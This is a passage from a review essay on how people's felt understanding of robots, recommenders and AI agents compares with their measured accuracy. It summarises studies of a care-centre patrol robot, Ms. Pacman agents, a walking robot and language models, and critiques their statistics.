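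The explanations improved both the ratings and the measured result. Participants rated their understanding of the questions' purpose higher (p = 0.026), found the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002), and reported a lower workload (p = 0.002). After ten questions, the robot's learned reward function led to better movements (p < 0.001).

That last result measures the robot's learning and only indirectly the users' understanding. Merker and colleagues' method also has the robot interpret answers after an explanation as if people had considered only the feature it named, so some of the gain could come from this assumption and not from better answers. No scored question tested whether participants knew what the robot was trying to find out.

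Despite their higher ratings on other measures, participants did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113), and their rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference (p = 0.231). Some liked knowing which feature to focus on, while others wanted to weigh all the features themselves. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

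## Training and weeks of contact with a robot

Most of the studies so far taught people about a robot or agent and tested them in the same sitting. The user of the delivery robot would more likely get a short introduction and then pass the robot in the corridor for months. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed the staff of a care centre through a tutorial and five weeks of work alongside a robot. They knew of no earlier study that had tracked people's understanding of a robot in everyday use.

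Other researchers had collected both ratings and test scores in shorter studies without making the comparison a main question. Gebellí and colleagues say this of *Questioning the Robot* (Kontogiorgos and Shah, 2025), which measured both kinds of understanding alongside seven other things, including trust and cognitive load, and of *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021). In the 2021 study, 90 people watched videos of simulated delivery drones that explained what they were doing. The viewers answered two open-ended questions that tested whether they had understood the simulation, and rated their understanding on a five-point scale. Gebellí and colleagues quote the paper's remark that participants tended to overestimate their understanding, though that again depends on how one converts ratings into scores. The viewers also had little time to learn, since the busiest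 video showed ten drones and nine unexpected events in 95 seconds.

### A patrol robot in a rehabilitation unit

The robot in the care centre, a wheeled TIAGo LITE with a screen on its chest, patrolled the rooms of mostly elderly patients on a schedule set by staff. If it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open, it sent an alert and a camera image to the phones of the staff on shift. Whoever pressed "I handle it" stopped the alarm on the other phones and went to the room. An "explain me more" button gave more information about an alert. When the robot got lost or blocked, it gave staff instructions for helping it.

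Over the five weeks, the robot travelled more than 78 km and entered 7,656 rooms. The participants were 9 nurses and 22 nursing assistants, only two of whom had actively helped design the system. Two of the four researchers worked for PAL Robotics, which makes the robot.

Staff answered the same questionnaire before a hands-on tutorial, straight after it, and then once a week. Because of holidays and changing shifts, an average of 15 people took part in each round, for a total of 105 questionnaires. Staff first rated their overall understanding from 1 to 7, then answered six multiple-choice questions with five options each, so guessing would score 20%. After each answer, they rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7 and said how they knew.

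Gebellí and colleagues measure subjective understanding by averaging those six ratings, although the wording, "I am sure about this answer", is about confidence. The distinction probably matters little here, because the average correlated strongly with the overall rating of understanding (r = 0.80).

### Learnable and unlearnable features

The study's most useful idea was to separate questions by whether a participant could have found out the answer. A feature of the robot counted as learnable for a participant if the information had been accessible to her by the time she was asked, and unlearnable otherwise.

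| Question | How staff could learn the answer |
|---|---|
| What happens after someone presses "I handle it"? (asked twice, in nearly the same words) | Attending the tutorial |
| What will the robot do after a closed-door alarm? | Working while the robot was running |
| What should you do when the robot is obstructed? | Working while the robot was running |
| How does the robot detect a standing person? | Requesting a related explanation |
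| How does the robot detect a closed door? | Requesting a related explanation |

One nurse might be able to learn the answer to a question that a colleague could not, because the colleague had never asked for the explanation. This lets researchers check directly whether people notice the limits of what they have learned. If they do, a tutorial about the button should make them more certain about the button without changing how certain they are about doors.

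### Before and after the tutorial

Nineteen people completed the questionnaire both before and after the tutorial. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Questions | Rating before | Rating after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the tutorial | 0.14 | 0.53 | 13% | 42% |
| Not covered | 0.16 | 0.41 | 24% | 30% |

Ratings rose both on the questions that the tutorial covered and on those it didn't (p < 0.001 for each). Accuracy rose clearly only on the covered questions (p < 0.001). On the others, the 19 people went from about 18 correct answers out of 76 to about 23 (p = 0.37).

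People did keep some track of what they had been taught, since their ratings rose more on the questions that the tutorial covered. Their average rating for uncovered questions also rose, from about 2 to about 3.5 on the original 1-to-7 scale, assuming that 1 was converted to 0 and 7 to 1. That is still below the midpoint, so the tutorial made staff less doubtful about things it had not explained, but not confident about them.

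This comparison follows the same people and is the most reliable in the study. But with only 19 people, a real gain of ten percentage points on the uncovered questions could easily have gone undetected. The covered questions test a single fact about one button. Participants had trouble picking out even that fact minutes after the tutorial, perhaps because one wrong option says that a live camera image appears after the button is pressed. The phone does show a camera image, but with the alert.

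The study also had no group that answered the questionnaire twice without a tutorial in between. People may feel surer the second time because they have seen the questions before, which would raise ratings both on questions the tutorial covered and on those it didn't.

### More hours, higher ratings

For the weekly questionnaires, the researchers also counted the two questions about the robot's behaviour at work as learnable. Only the questions about how it detects people and doors could still count as unlearnable, and only for staff who had not requested a related explanation. They then compared the ratings and scores with the hours each person had been logged in to the robot's phone app.

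| Features | Correlation of hours with ratings | Correlation of hours with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 0.62 (p < 0.001) | 0.10 (p = 0.42) |
| Unlearnable | 0.30 (p = 0.004) | −0.40 (p < 0.001) |

Staff with more hours were more confident about both learnable and unlearnable features. They were not detectably more accurate on the learnable features, and they were less accurate on the unlearnable ones. Gebellí and colleagues were surprised by the lower accuracy, since they had expected no difference. They suggest that some of the robot's behaviour is counterintuitive and that nothing corrected the staff's first guesses.

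Doors are a plausible example. The robot concludes that a door is closed when it finds no path into the room, so a trolley parked in an open doorway could presumably trigger a closed-door alert. A nurse who believes that the robot recognises the door's flat surface would probably think the alert was a fault. She would find nothing on her phone to correct her unless she pressed the button for more information.

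The staff's accounts of how they knew the answers are consistent with this. Before the tutorial, most said they were guessing, and right after it, most credited the tutorial. In later weeks they increasingly credited "using the robot", even for things they had earlier attributed to the tutorial. Guessing remained a common explanation for answers with middling ratings. Gebellí and colleagues propose that growing comfortable with a system raises people's sense of understanding in general, including of things they have only imagined.

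### How far to trust the correlations

The 67 weekly questionnaires behind these correlations came from at most 31 people, but the analysis treats them as 67 separate cases. Someone with a wrong idea about doors could repeat it every week as her logged-in hours went up, and each repetition would count as new evidence. If the questionnaires carried only as much information as 31 people answering once, the correlation of 0.30 would no longer be significant (p ≈ 0.10), but the fall in accuracy still would be (p ≈ 0.03). The strong relation between hours and ratings on learnable features would also remain clearly significant.

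The printed correlation and p-value are also inconsistent. With 67 cases, r = 0.30 gives p ≈ 0.014, not the printed 0.004, which would require a correlation of about 0.35. One of the two numbers may be a misprint. Either way, p is below 0.05 if the 67 cases are independent.

A correlation across questionnaires also can't establish that anyone's accuracy fell, because people who used the app a lot may have differed from the start. The way questions were sorted could also add to the correlation. A question left the unlearnable category once someone had requested the related explanation, so staff with many hours who still had questions in that category had gone weeks without asking, perhaps because they were already sure of a wrong answer. Following each person's answers from week to week would separate these possibilities.

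The researchers also compared staff who had worked with the robot for up to a week with those who had worked with it for at least a month. Ratings were higher in the more experienced group for both learnable features (0.58 against 0.36) and unlearnable ones (0.45 against 0.27). That group's accuracy was 37% against 30% on learnable features and 17% against 20% on unlearnable ones, where both scores were about what guessing would give. None of these differences was significant (p = 0.10 and 0.12 for the ratings).

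Those p-values are odd given the reported group sizes of 23 and 28 and rating differences of about 0.8 standard deviations. Such results would normally give p-values below 0.01, and the printed ones would fit groups of eight or nine. The group sizes also add up to 51, although only 31 people took part, so some people must count more than once in a test that assumes independent groups. The comparison is therefore weak support for Gebellí and colleagues' suggestion that using the system affects people's ratings more than merely working near it, though the suggestion may be true.

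### Workings, routines and objectives

None of the six questions is about what the robot is trying to achieve. Only one, about what the robot does after a closed-door alarm, clearly tests whether staff can predict its behaviour. The others are about a button, the robot's sensors and what staff should do when the robot is stuck. The paper doesn't describe a learned reward function. The staff knew much of the robot's objective because they themselves had decided which rooms it should check and when.

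The results therefore apply to a robot's hidden objective only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for the delivery robot, because the user cannot learn its trade-off, in this sense, while the corridor stays empty. Months of trips down the empty corridor could make her more confident in her mistaken belief without giving her any reason to change it.

### Five days with a music recommender

An older study found a similar pattern with software. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people an internet radio service that chose songs by machine learning and let users correct it, for example by telling it to prefer garage rock. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on how to use it, and 30 people, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it judged two artists to be similar. Everyone then used the service as they liked for five days.

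Participants answered six questions at the start and end that tested what they knew. Each question gave an aim, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and participants chose which of four actions would best achieve it. The researchers weighted each answer by how many options the participant could rule out, but the comparison between groups was nearly the same without this weighting.

People who had learned how the recommender worked scored higher on the first day (p = 0.004) and on the last (p < 0.001). Neither group's average score changed significantly in between. Their confidence in their understanding, rated from 1 to 7, went differently:

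| Tutorial | Confidence, day 1 | Confidence, day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Use only | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Use and workings | 5.6 | 5.3 |

On the first day, the group with the shorter tutorial, which knew less, was also less confident (p = 0.015). By the fifth day the difference in confidence had gone, although the difference in knowledge remained. The longer tutorial's effect on knowledge would therefore not have been visible from the final confidence ratings alone. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the group with the shorter tutorial had convinced themselves they were right. They report no test of whether that group's rise in confidence was significant, so the stronger evidence is that the two groups ended up equally confident despite unequal knowledge.

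The group with the longer tutorial did not become more confident with use, and its average confidence fell slightly. This is some evidence against the idea that familiarity makes everyone feel they understand the robot better. Use may mainly reassure people who were still unsure after training. The hospital study can't test this explanation because everyone there was offered much the same tutorial.

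Contact with a system sometimes teaches people how it works. Kulesza and colleagues mention earlier work on gesture recognition in which repeated use taught people the system's most important features. But they also describe *How It Works*, a 2007 field study by Tullio and colleagues, in which displays predicted whether office workers were free to be interrupted and gave reasons such as "talking detected". According to Kulesza and colleagues, people's mental models were hard to change even when they knew of evidence against them. Gebellí and colleagues add that extra information was not associated with better understanding in that study, and they think the contrast with the music recommender suggests that the kind of information matters.

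The two groups differed more in their other opinions of the recommender than in their final confidence ratings. When asked to pick adjectives for it, people who had the shorter tutorial chose words such as "confusing" and "complex", while those who had the longer one more often chose "simplistic" or "annoying". The researchers compared these words only informally, and the overall shares of positive and negative words did not differ significantly between the groups. People whose test scores improved most over the five days were also more likely to say that adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort (p = 0.041), though the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. How much people knew at the end did not predict how satisfied they were with the songs.

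## Users' confidence in their own answers

Average ratings like those from the care centre cannot show whether users know which of their predictions to doubt. In 2025, Towers and colleagues asked people to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pacman and recorded each person's confidence in each answer. Readers can calculate both calibration and discrimination from the published figures.

### Four goals and four explanations

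One of the four agents received a point for every dot it ate, and another received a point for every energy pill and every blue ghost. A survival agent received half a point for every time step it stayed alive. The last agent lost half a point for every time step, so it did best by dying quickly. Someone debugging an agent has to recognise irrational behaviour like this as well as sensible play.

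The 100 participants, recruited on Prolific, were native English speakers in North America and the UK. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation in random order and answered four questions with each, which gave 1,600 answers. Each question showed one moment from the game with an explanation, and participants chose a goal and rated their confidence in that choice on a five-point scale. After each set of four questions, they also rated their overall confidence, how easy the goals were to identify, and how well the explanation helped them understand.

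| Explanation | What participants saw | Right answers | Overall confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | What the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action description | A sentence about the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
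| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants rated their understanding almost equally with videos and with next-action descriptions, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points higher with videos (guessing would score 25%). The question was "How well did the explanation help you understand the agent's goal?", so it is very unlikely that they were rating only how readable the sentences were. Still, the top answer was labelled "Completely Understood", which may have led some people to rate the sentence itself. The delivery robot's "I am about to turn left" is similarly easy to understand but doesn't explain why the robot turns.

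Reward forecasts came second in accuracy and last in all three ratings. A designer who relied on the ratings would drop them and keep the next-action descriptions. But the forecasts' advantage in accuracy came mostly from one goal. Only the agent that tried to die had negative reward forecasts, so participants could identify it from the minus signs, and 50.5% of their answers for it were correct. They were right about 30% of the time on the other three goals together. The low ratings were therefore fair for most of the forecasts participants saw.

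With the next-action descriptions, participants also appeared to do well on only one agent, the survival agent, answering 46.5% of its questions correctly. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers with these descriptions, although it was the right answer to only 100 of the questions. Someone who picked it that often at random would get 36% of the survival questions right and do worse on the others. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die.

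With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. With videos, people still confused agents whose strategies overlapped. They recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but they recognised the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time and mistook it for the pill-and-ghost agent about as often.

### Accuracy at each level of confidence

The next table gives the share of answers that were correct at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets. The "All" column combines the answers from the four kinds of explanation.

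| Confidence | All | Videos | Reward forecasts | Next-action descriptions | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 47.7% (44) | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |
| Unconfident | 25.3% (229) | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
| Neutral | 32.9% (468) | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
| Confident | 38.3% (677) | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
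| Very confident | 36.8% (182) | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |

Overall, accuracy rises by 13 percentage points between "unconfident" and "confident" and then levels off. Accuracy for "very unconfident" is surprisingly high, but it comes from only 44 answers, 21 of them right. Even if those answers were independent, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 33% and 62%. A few people may also have read the scale backwards.

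People's confidence broadly tracked their accuracy when they saw videos, apart from five answers at the lowest confidence level, but not when they saw next-action descriptions. Towers and colleagues describe the relation for next-action descriptions as reversed, with accuracy falling at each higher level of confidence. Their figures don't quite support this, because accuracy is flat across the three middle levels, which hold 343 of the 400 answers, and the two outer levels hold only 9 and 48.

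Discrimination, or how well users' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is 0.56 for videos, 0.53 for saliency maps, 0.51 for reward forecasts and 0.47 for next-action descriptions, where 0.5 is chance. If the answers were independent, the result for videos would be unlikely to occur by chance (p ≈ 0.02), but the other three easily could. These figures also pool people who use the confidence scale differently, which can hide some of an individual's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

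Across all 1,600 answers, the figure is 0.54. It is this high partly because people were both more confident and more accurate when they had videos. Comparing only answers given with the same kind of explanation lowers it to 0.52.

Even 0.56 would not help a supervisor much. If she rechecked every video answer about which the participant felt neutral or worse, she would recheck 129 of the 400 answers and catch 70 of the 187 mistakes. Rechecking 129 answers at random would catch about 60.

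### Guessing without knowing it

When people are guessing, their confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, because only luck determines which are right. Accuracy with next-action descriptions and saliency maps was close to chance. Confidence discriminated poorly there because people learned little about the goal from the explanations, so the result cannot be used to judge their insight into their own knowledge.

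A person who is guessing can still be perfectly calibrated by saying so, but these participants rarely did. Of their 800 answers with next-action descriptions and saliency maps, they rated 23 "very unconfident" and 408 "confident" or "very confident". Most of them apparently believed they had learned something from the explanation.

Towers and colleagues conclude that users were generally overconfident, but the extent depends on what probability each confidence rating represents. If "very unconfident" means a pure guess (25%), "very confident" means certainty, and the ratings between them are evenly spaced, users were overconfident by 23 percentage points with videos and 44 with next-action descriptions. If "very confident" means only 70% sure, they were overconfident by 2 and 25 points, respectively.

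The conclusion that participants were overconfident is therefore secure for next-action descriptions but doubtful for videos. Video answers that participants rated "confident" or "very confident" were right 57% of the time, and some people would consider that enough to justify the word when choosing among four options. With the other three explanations, such answers were right 29% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with any meaning of "confident".

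### What four questions can show about one person

Towers and colleagues also report that participants' ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. They show this with bar charts but give no correlation coefficients. The larger problem is that each participant answered only four questions per explanation.

With videos, 9 people got none of the four questions right, 24 got one, 23 got two, 33 got three and 11 got all four. These scores vary somewhat more than they would if everyone had the same chance of answering each question correctly. The estimated reliability of the scores, based on that difference, is about 0.35. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 between rating and knowledge would be measured as about 0.26.

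With the other three explanations, people's scores varied no more than they would by chance, or barely more, so there were no detectable lasting differences between people for a rating to track. Even across all 16 questions, individual scores ranged from 1 right answer to 9, about what one would expect from 100 people of equal ability.

The lack of correlation is thus weak evidence that people cannot judge their own understanding. The comparison of averages, each based on 400 answers, is much stronger evidence, but for the narrower conclusion that a researcher could not have used the ratings of understanding to tell which explanation was informative.

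Participants who spent longer on the questions got more right (r = 0.325). Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak and say that slower participants were not significantly more accurate, but with 100 people a correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.001. Some of the correlation may come from people who clicked through without reading, since the survey had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions. These people could also have weakened the relation between confidence and accuracy. Towers and colleagues say that if they ran the survey again, they would add attention checks and ask more questions about each explanation.

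They also write that earlier studies by Huber and colleagues and by Septon and colleagues found the same combination of high confidence and poor performance. But Huber and colleagues measured satisfaction, not confidence, and the people who saw reward bars in Septon and colleagues' study did fairly well. Siu and colleagues' work on formal specifications is a closer match because it measured both confidence and accuracy.

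### Predicting a walking robot's next move

For *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues filmed Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it turned, set off, passed a pedestrian or met one at a crossing. They recruited 210 people on Prolific, and each watched ten clips of about ten seconds each. After each clip, participants predicted what the robot would do next by choosing from six options, including "other", and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

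In some clips the robot gave no signal. In others it leaned, bowed, moved its arm, or used lights, a spoken phrase or text such as "TURNING LEFT".

| Signal | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | about 4.7 |
| Body movement | about 44% | about 4.2 |
| Speech | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

Without a signal, people did slightly worse than the 17% accuracy expected from random guessing, yet they rated their confidence above the midpoint of the scale. Body movement tripled their accuracy but made them less confident. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people found the movements informative but not reliable. Alternatively, a robot walking quietly may look easy to predict, and an unexpected bow may have made people notice that they had been making an assumption.

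Speech and text raised both accuracy and confidence, but this is weaker evidence of understanding because the robot had announced many of the answers. The videos may also have made these signals seem more effective than they would be in practice, since someone in a noisy street or standing behind the robot could miss them.

On calibration, the averages suggest that body movement narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by lowering confidence and raising accuracy. They don't show how often people were right at each level of confidence. They also don't show discrimination within one kind of clip, meaning whether people were more confident when they were right, because Cohen and colleagues don't give separate averages for right and wrong answers. Across the two kinds of clip, the averages do show poor discrimination. A person who saw both kinds and double-checked the predictions she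 felt least sure of would start with the clips where the robot moved expressively, even though she would have made more mistakes on the clips where it gave no signal.

### Predicting what a language model will answer

Large language models can explain their answers fluently, whether or not the explanations describe how they reached those answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict the answers of GPT-4, by then an old model. Their 28 volunteers read a yes/no question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants made each prediction first without the model's explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth told them to predict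 the model's answer rather than give their own.

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. If a rating of 1 means 50% confidence and 5 means 100%, overconfidence grew from 16 to 29 percentage points.

Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations improved people's predictions. But each figure is based on about 700 answers, so a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The change also varied with the type of question, from a loss of two points to a gain of six. People did worst when the second question altered an assumption behind the first, with 36% right before the explanation and 40% after it, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

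The rise in confidence is much larger, but its cause is uncertain. Participants saw the explanation only in the later phase, and no group went through both phases without one, so practice could account for some of the extra confidence, as with the care-centre tutorial. Overconfidence probably grew, judging by the average confidence Hong and Roth report for each phase, but these averages do not show whether people became better or worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

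Some people realise that they don't understand an algorithm. Popowski and colleagues had 1,250 people predict which of two social media posts an algorithm would rank higher. The 25 algorithms ranged from a count of likes to ratings by a language model. People whose account of the algorithm was completely wrong predicted correctly 55% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and many expressed doubt. One wrote "I'm really not sure" before proposing that the algorithm favoured right-leaning topics.

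These comments are not confidence ratings, so they cannot be used to measure calibration or discrimination. They do contrast with the confident guesses about Ms. Pacman, perhaps because the procedures differed. Popowski and colleagues gave people practice questions and told them after each one whether they had been right, while Towers and colleagues describe no such practice.

Feedback can also make people rightly confident in their predictions while they are wrong about the objective. One participant ranked posts with fewer words higher and explained that "more often than not I was always proven right for doing so". She got 87% right, but the algorithm combined likes, retweets and views and did not use length. High confidence in her predictions would have been well calibrated, but the same confidence about the algorithm's objective would have been misplaced. Anyone who measures confidence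 therefore has to specify whether it refers to the predictions or the objective.

Most people's predictions about a language model can also err in the same direction. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid participants for accurate predictions of what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in problems about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to people's own choices than to the model's. Participants with more experience of such systems were not detectably more accurate. These results concern accuracy, not confidence, but they suggest that a colleague whom a user asks for a second opinion may make the same mistake as the user.

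### Judging whether a language model is right

Studies of a related question, whether people can tell when a language model's answer is correct, report more detailed figures. These studies do not test whether users understand the model's behaviour, because a user might predict exactly what a model will answer without knowing whether the answer is true. But robot researchers could copy the way they measure confidence.

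*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) showed people one answer from a language model or another person and asked whether the same source would get a different question right. When people expected a right answer, they were more often correct about other people than about models. Their confidence was also less clearly related to models' later performance than to other people's.

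In the first experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and gave the probability that each answer was correct as a percentage. The researchers calculated calibration error and discrimination separately. They could also compare people's estimates with the probability that each model had assigned to its own answer.

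Calibration error was much larger for people than for the models. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by overestimating the models, which answered 50% to 55% of the questions correctly. People were only a little better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination scores of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information that would have helped people judge the answers.

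In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in the models' answers when the explanations were long, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

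## Why feeling and accuracy part, and what brings them closer

Psychologists and philosophers were asking why people overestimate how much they understand long before anyone explained a robot's decisions to a user, and they have proposed several causes. More than one can affect the same user at once, so experiments rarely separate their effects completely.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people believe they know how a zipper works until somebody asks them to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants first learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as can openers, and then wrote a step-by-step account of how four worked. Next they answered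 a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. They claimed less understanding after writing than before. They also overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

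*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four sources of the illusion, two of which fit robots well. First, people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. The user of the delivery robot knows that it has a map and a camera and favors short routes, and that feels like an explanation. Second, people have trouble imagining what a complete explanation would contain. The user can tell whether she knows the capital of France, but nobody has told her that a full account of the robot's objective includes the longest detour it will accept. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) adds that people get by with sparse frameworks partly because they can rely on others for the details.

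If this account is right, a user should rate her own understanding lower when she has to explain what she knows, even though she knows as much as before.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a rival account, in which people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The user can send and collect a parcel, so she may be giving a fair answer to a different question, "Can you use this robot?" If so, researchers could avoid much of the inflation in ratings by asking whether she could say when the robot will leave the direct corridor. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. The fall in ratings therefore need not come from discovering a particular gap, since trying to explain almost anything may make people more modest.

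### Five ratings of a loan model

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who used a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 people recruited on Prolific worked alone. Everyone saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet. Red and blue cells showed how far each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The colours came from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features so that

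predicted risk = 32% + the sum of the loan's Shapley values

In the data, 32% of all loans defaulted. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. But the model's features interact, so the same fact could affect another borrower's predicted risk differently. Each explanation adds up the features' effects for a single loan, and the user has to work out the general pattern across loans.

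Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the exact effects and interactions.

| Stage just completed | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring predictions with explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
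| Writing 50 to 100 words on how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the right answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding (p < 0.01). Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone's knowledge at that point, and no group kept exploring without explanations, so the study cannot show how much of the rise reflected better understanding. Both groups rated themselves significantly lower at the end than after exploring the explanations, as expected under the illusion of explanatory depth.

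Writing an explanation lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group. Those participants spent 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes for the online group, and Chromik and colleagues conclude that self-explanation works only for people willing to make the effort. The moderator's presence may also have made people more cautious about what they claimed.

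The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.87. These poor scores don't prove that a rating of 4 was too high. Six of the questions asked which band, about 20 percentage points wide, the predicted risk fell in, and someone could know which features mattered most and still choose the wrong band. The study is therefore better evidence that people revised their self-ratings than of how wrong their first ratings were.

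Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again, does not explain the fall in ratings. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes part of the related Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people overestimate their skills, to this tendency. But Chromik and colleagues averaged everyone's ratings, and regression to the mean does not lower a whole group's average.

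### Ease mistaken for understanding

Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although it strongly affects which explanations people accept. He attributed the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight. For example, a user who has just read why a robot turned left may feel that she would have expected the turn. By 2010 Trout was also linking the feeling to ease of processing, in a talk that the University of Pittsburgh's *What's a SOU Worth* (2010) lists as "Why Fluent Explanations Feel Truth-y". On this view, people treat the ease of following an explanation as a sign that they have understood it.

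We would then expect people to favour the easier of two explanations even when they learn no more from it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found roughly this in the first experiment of *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed 183 people photographs of 24 meals and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a certain level. For half the meals, the AI's explanation was four photographs of meals it considered similar, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

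Participants predicted 64% of the AI's decisions correctly with either explanation. They found the photographs less demanding (2.79 against 2.94 on a five-point scale) and trusted the AI slightly more with them (3.55 against 3.40), and 62% preferred that version. The differences in the ratings are small, and they may have arisen because participants thought the photographs were better evidence rather than because they found them easier, since participants also judged more often that the photographs were an appropriate basis for the decision.

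Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations from language models made people more confident than short ones did. Ease doesn't explain this well either, because long explanations take more work to read.

### Explanations without content

People may respond to being given a reason, whatever the reason is. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine to copy a few pages. Agreement was 60% when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the researcher gave the empty reason of having to make copies.

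Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea on 30 people with an IT background. Each used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten read how the app supposedly used the details and how certain it was.

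| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood how the app reached its results | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Median rating for that item (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p ≈ 0.02 for the difference between 2 and 8, but that is one item picked from a longer questionnaire. The difference between 8 and 6 could easily be due to chance. They also did not test what participants knew about the app. An empty explanation is unlikely to have taught participants much, but those given real explanations may have learned something that their ratings did not reflect.

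Other studies suggest that people don't accept just any explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people who got bogus explanations of an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs were less likely to follow the AI than people who got no explanation. People were also less satisfied with Huber and colleagues' altered Ms. Pacman screens than with no explanation.

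The two sets of results may be compatible, because users can't check an explanation like "necessary for the algorithm", while a picture that highlights the wrong part of an image looks like a mistake. If so, "I chose the best route to your office" would reassure the delivery robot's user more than a detailed reason that looked odd to her.

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. In Singh and colleagues' coffee-making study, people who didn't see the generated images got nothing in their place. People who saw the images were more satisfied, which could partly reflect having received something, but that would not explain why they also found the cause of the failure much more often.

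### Effort that feels like failure

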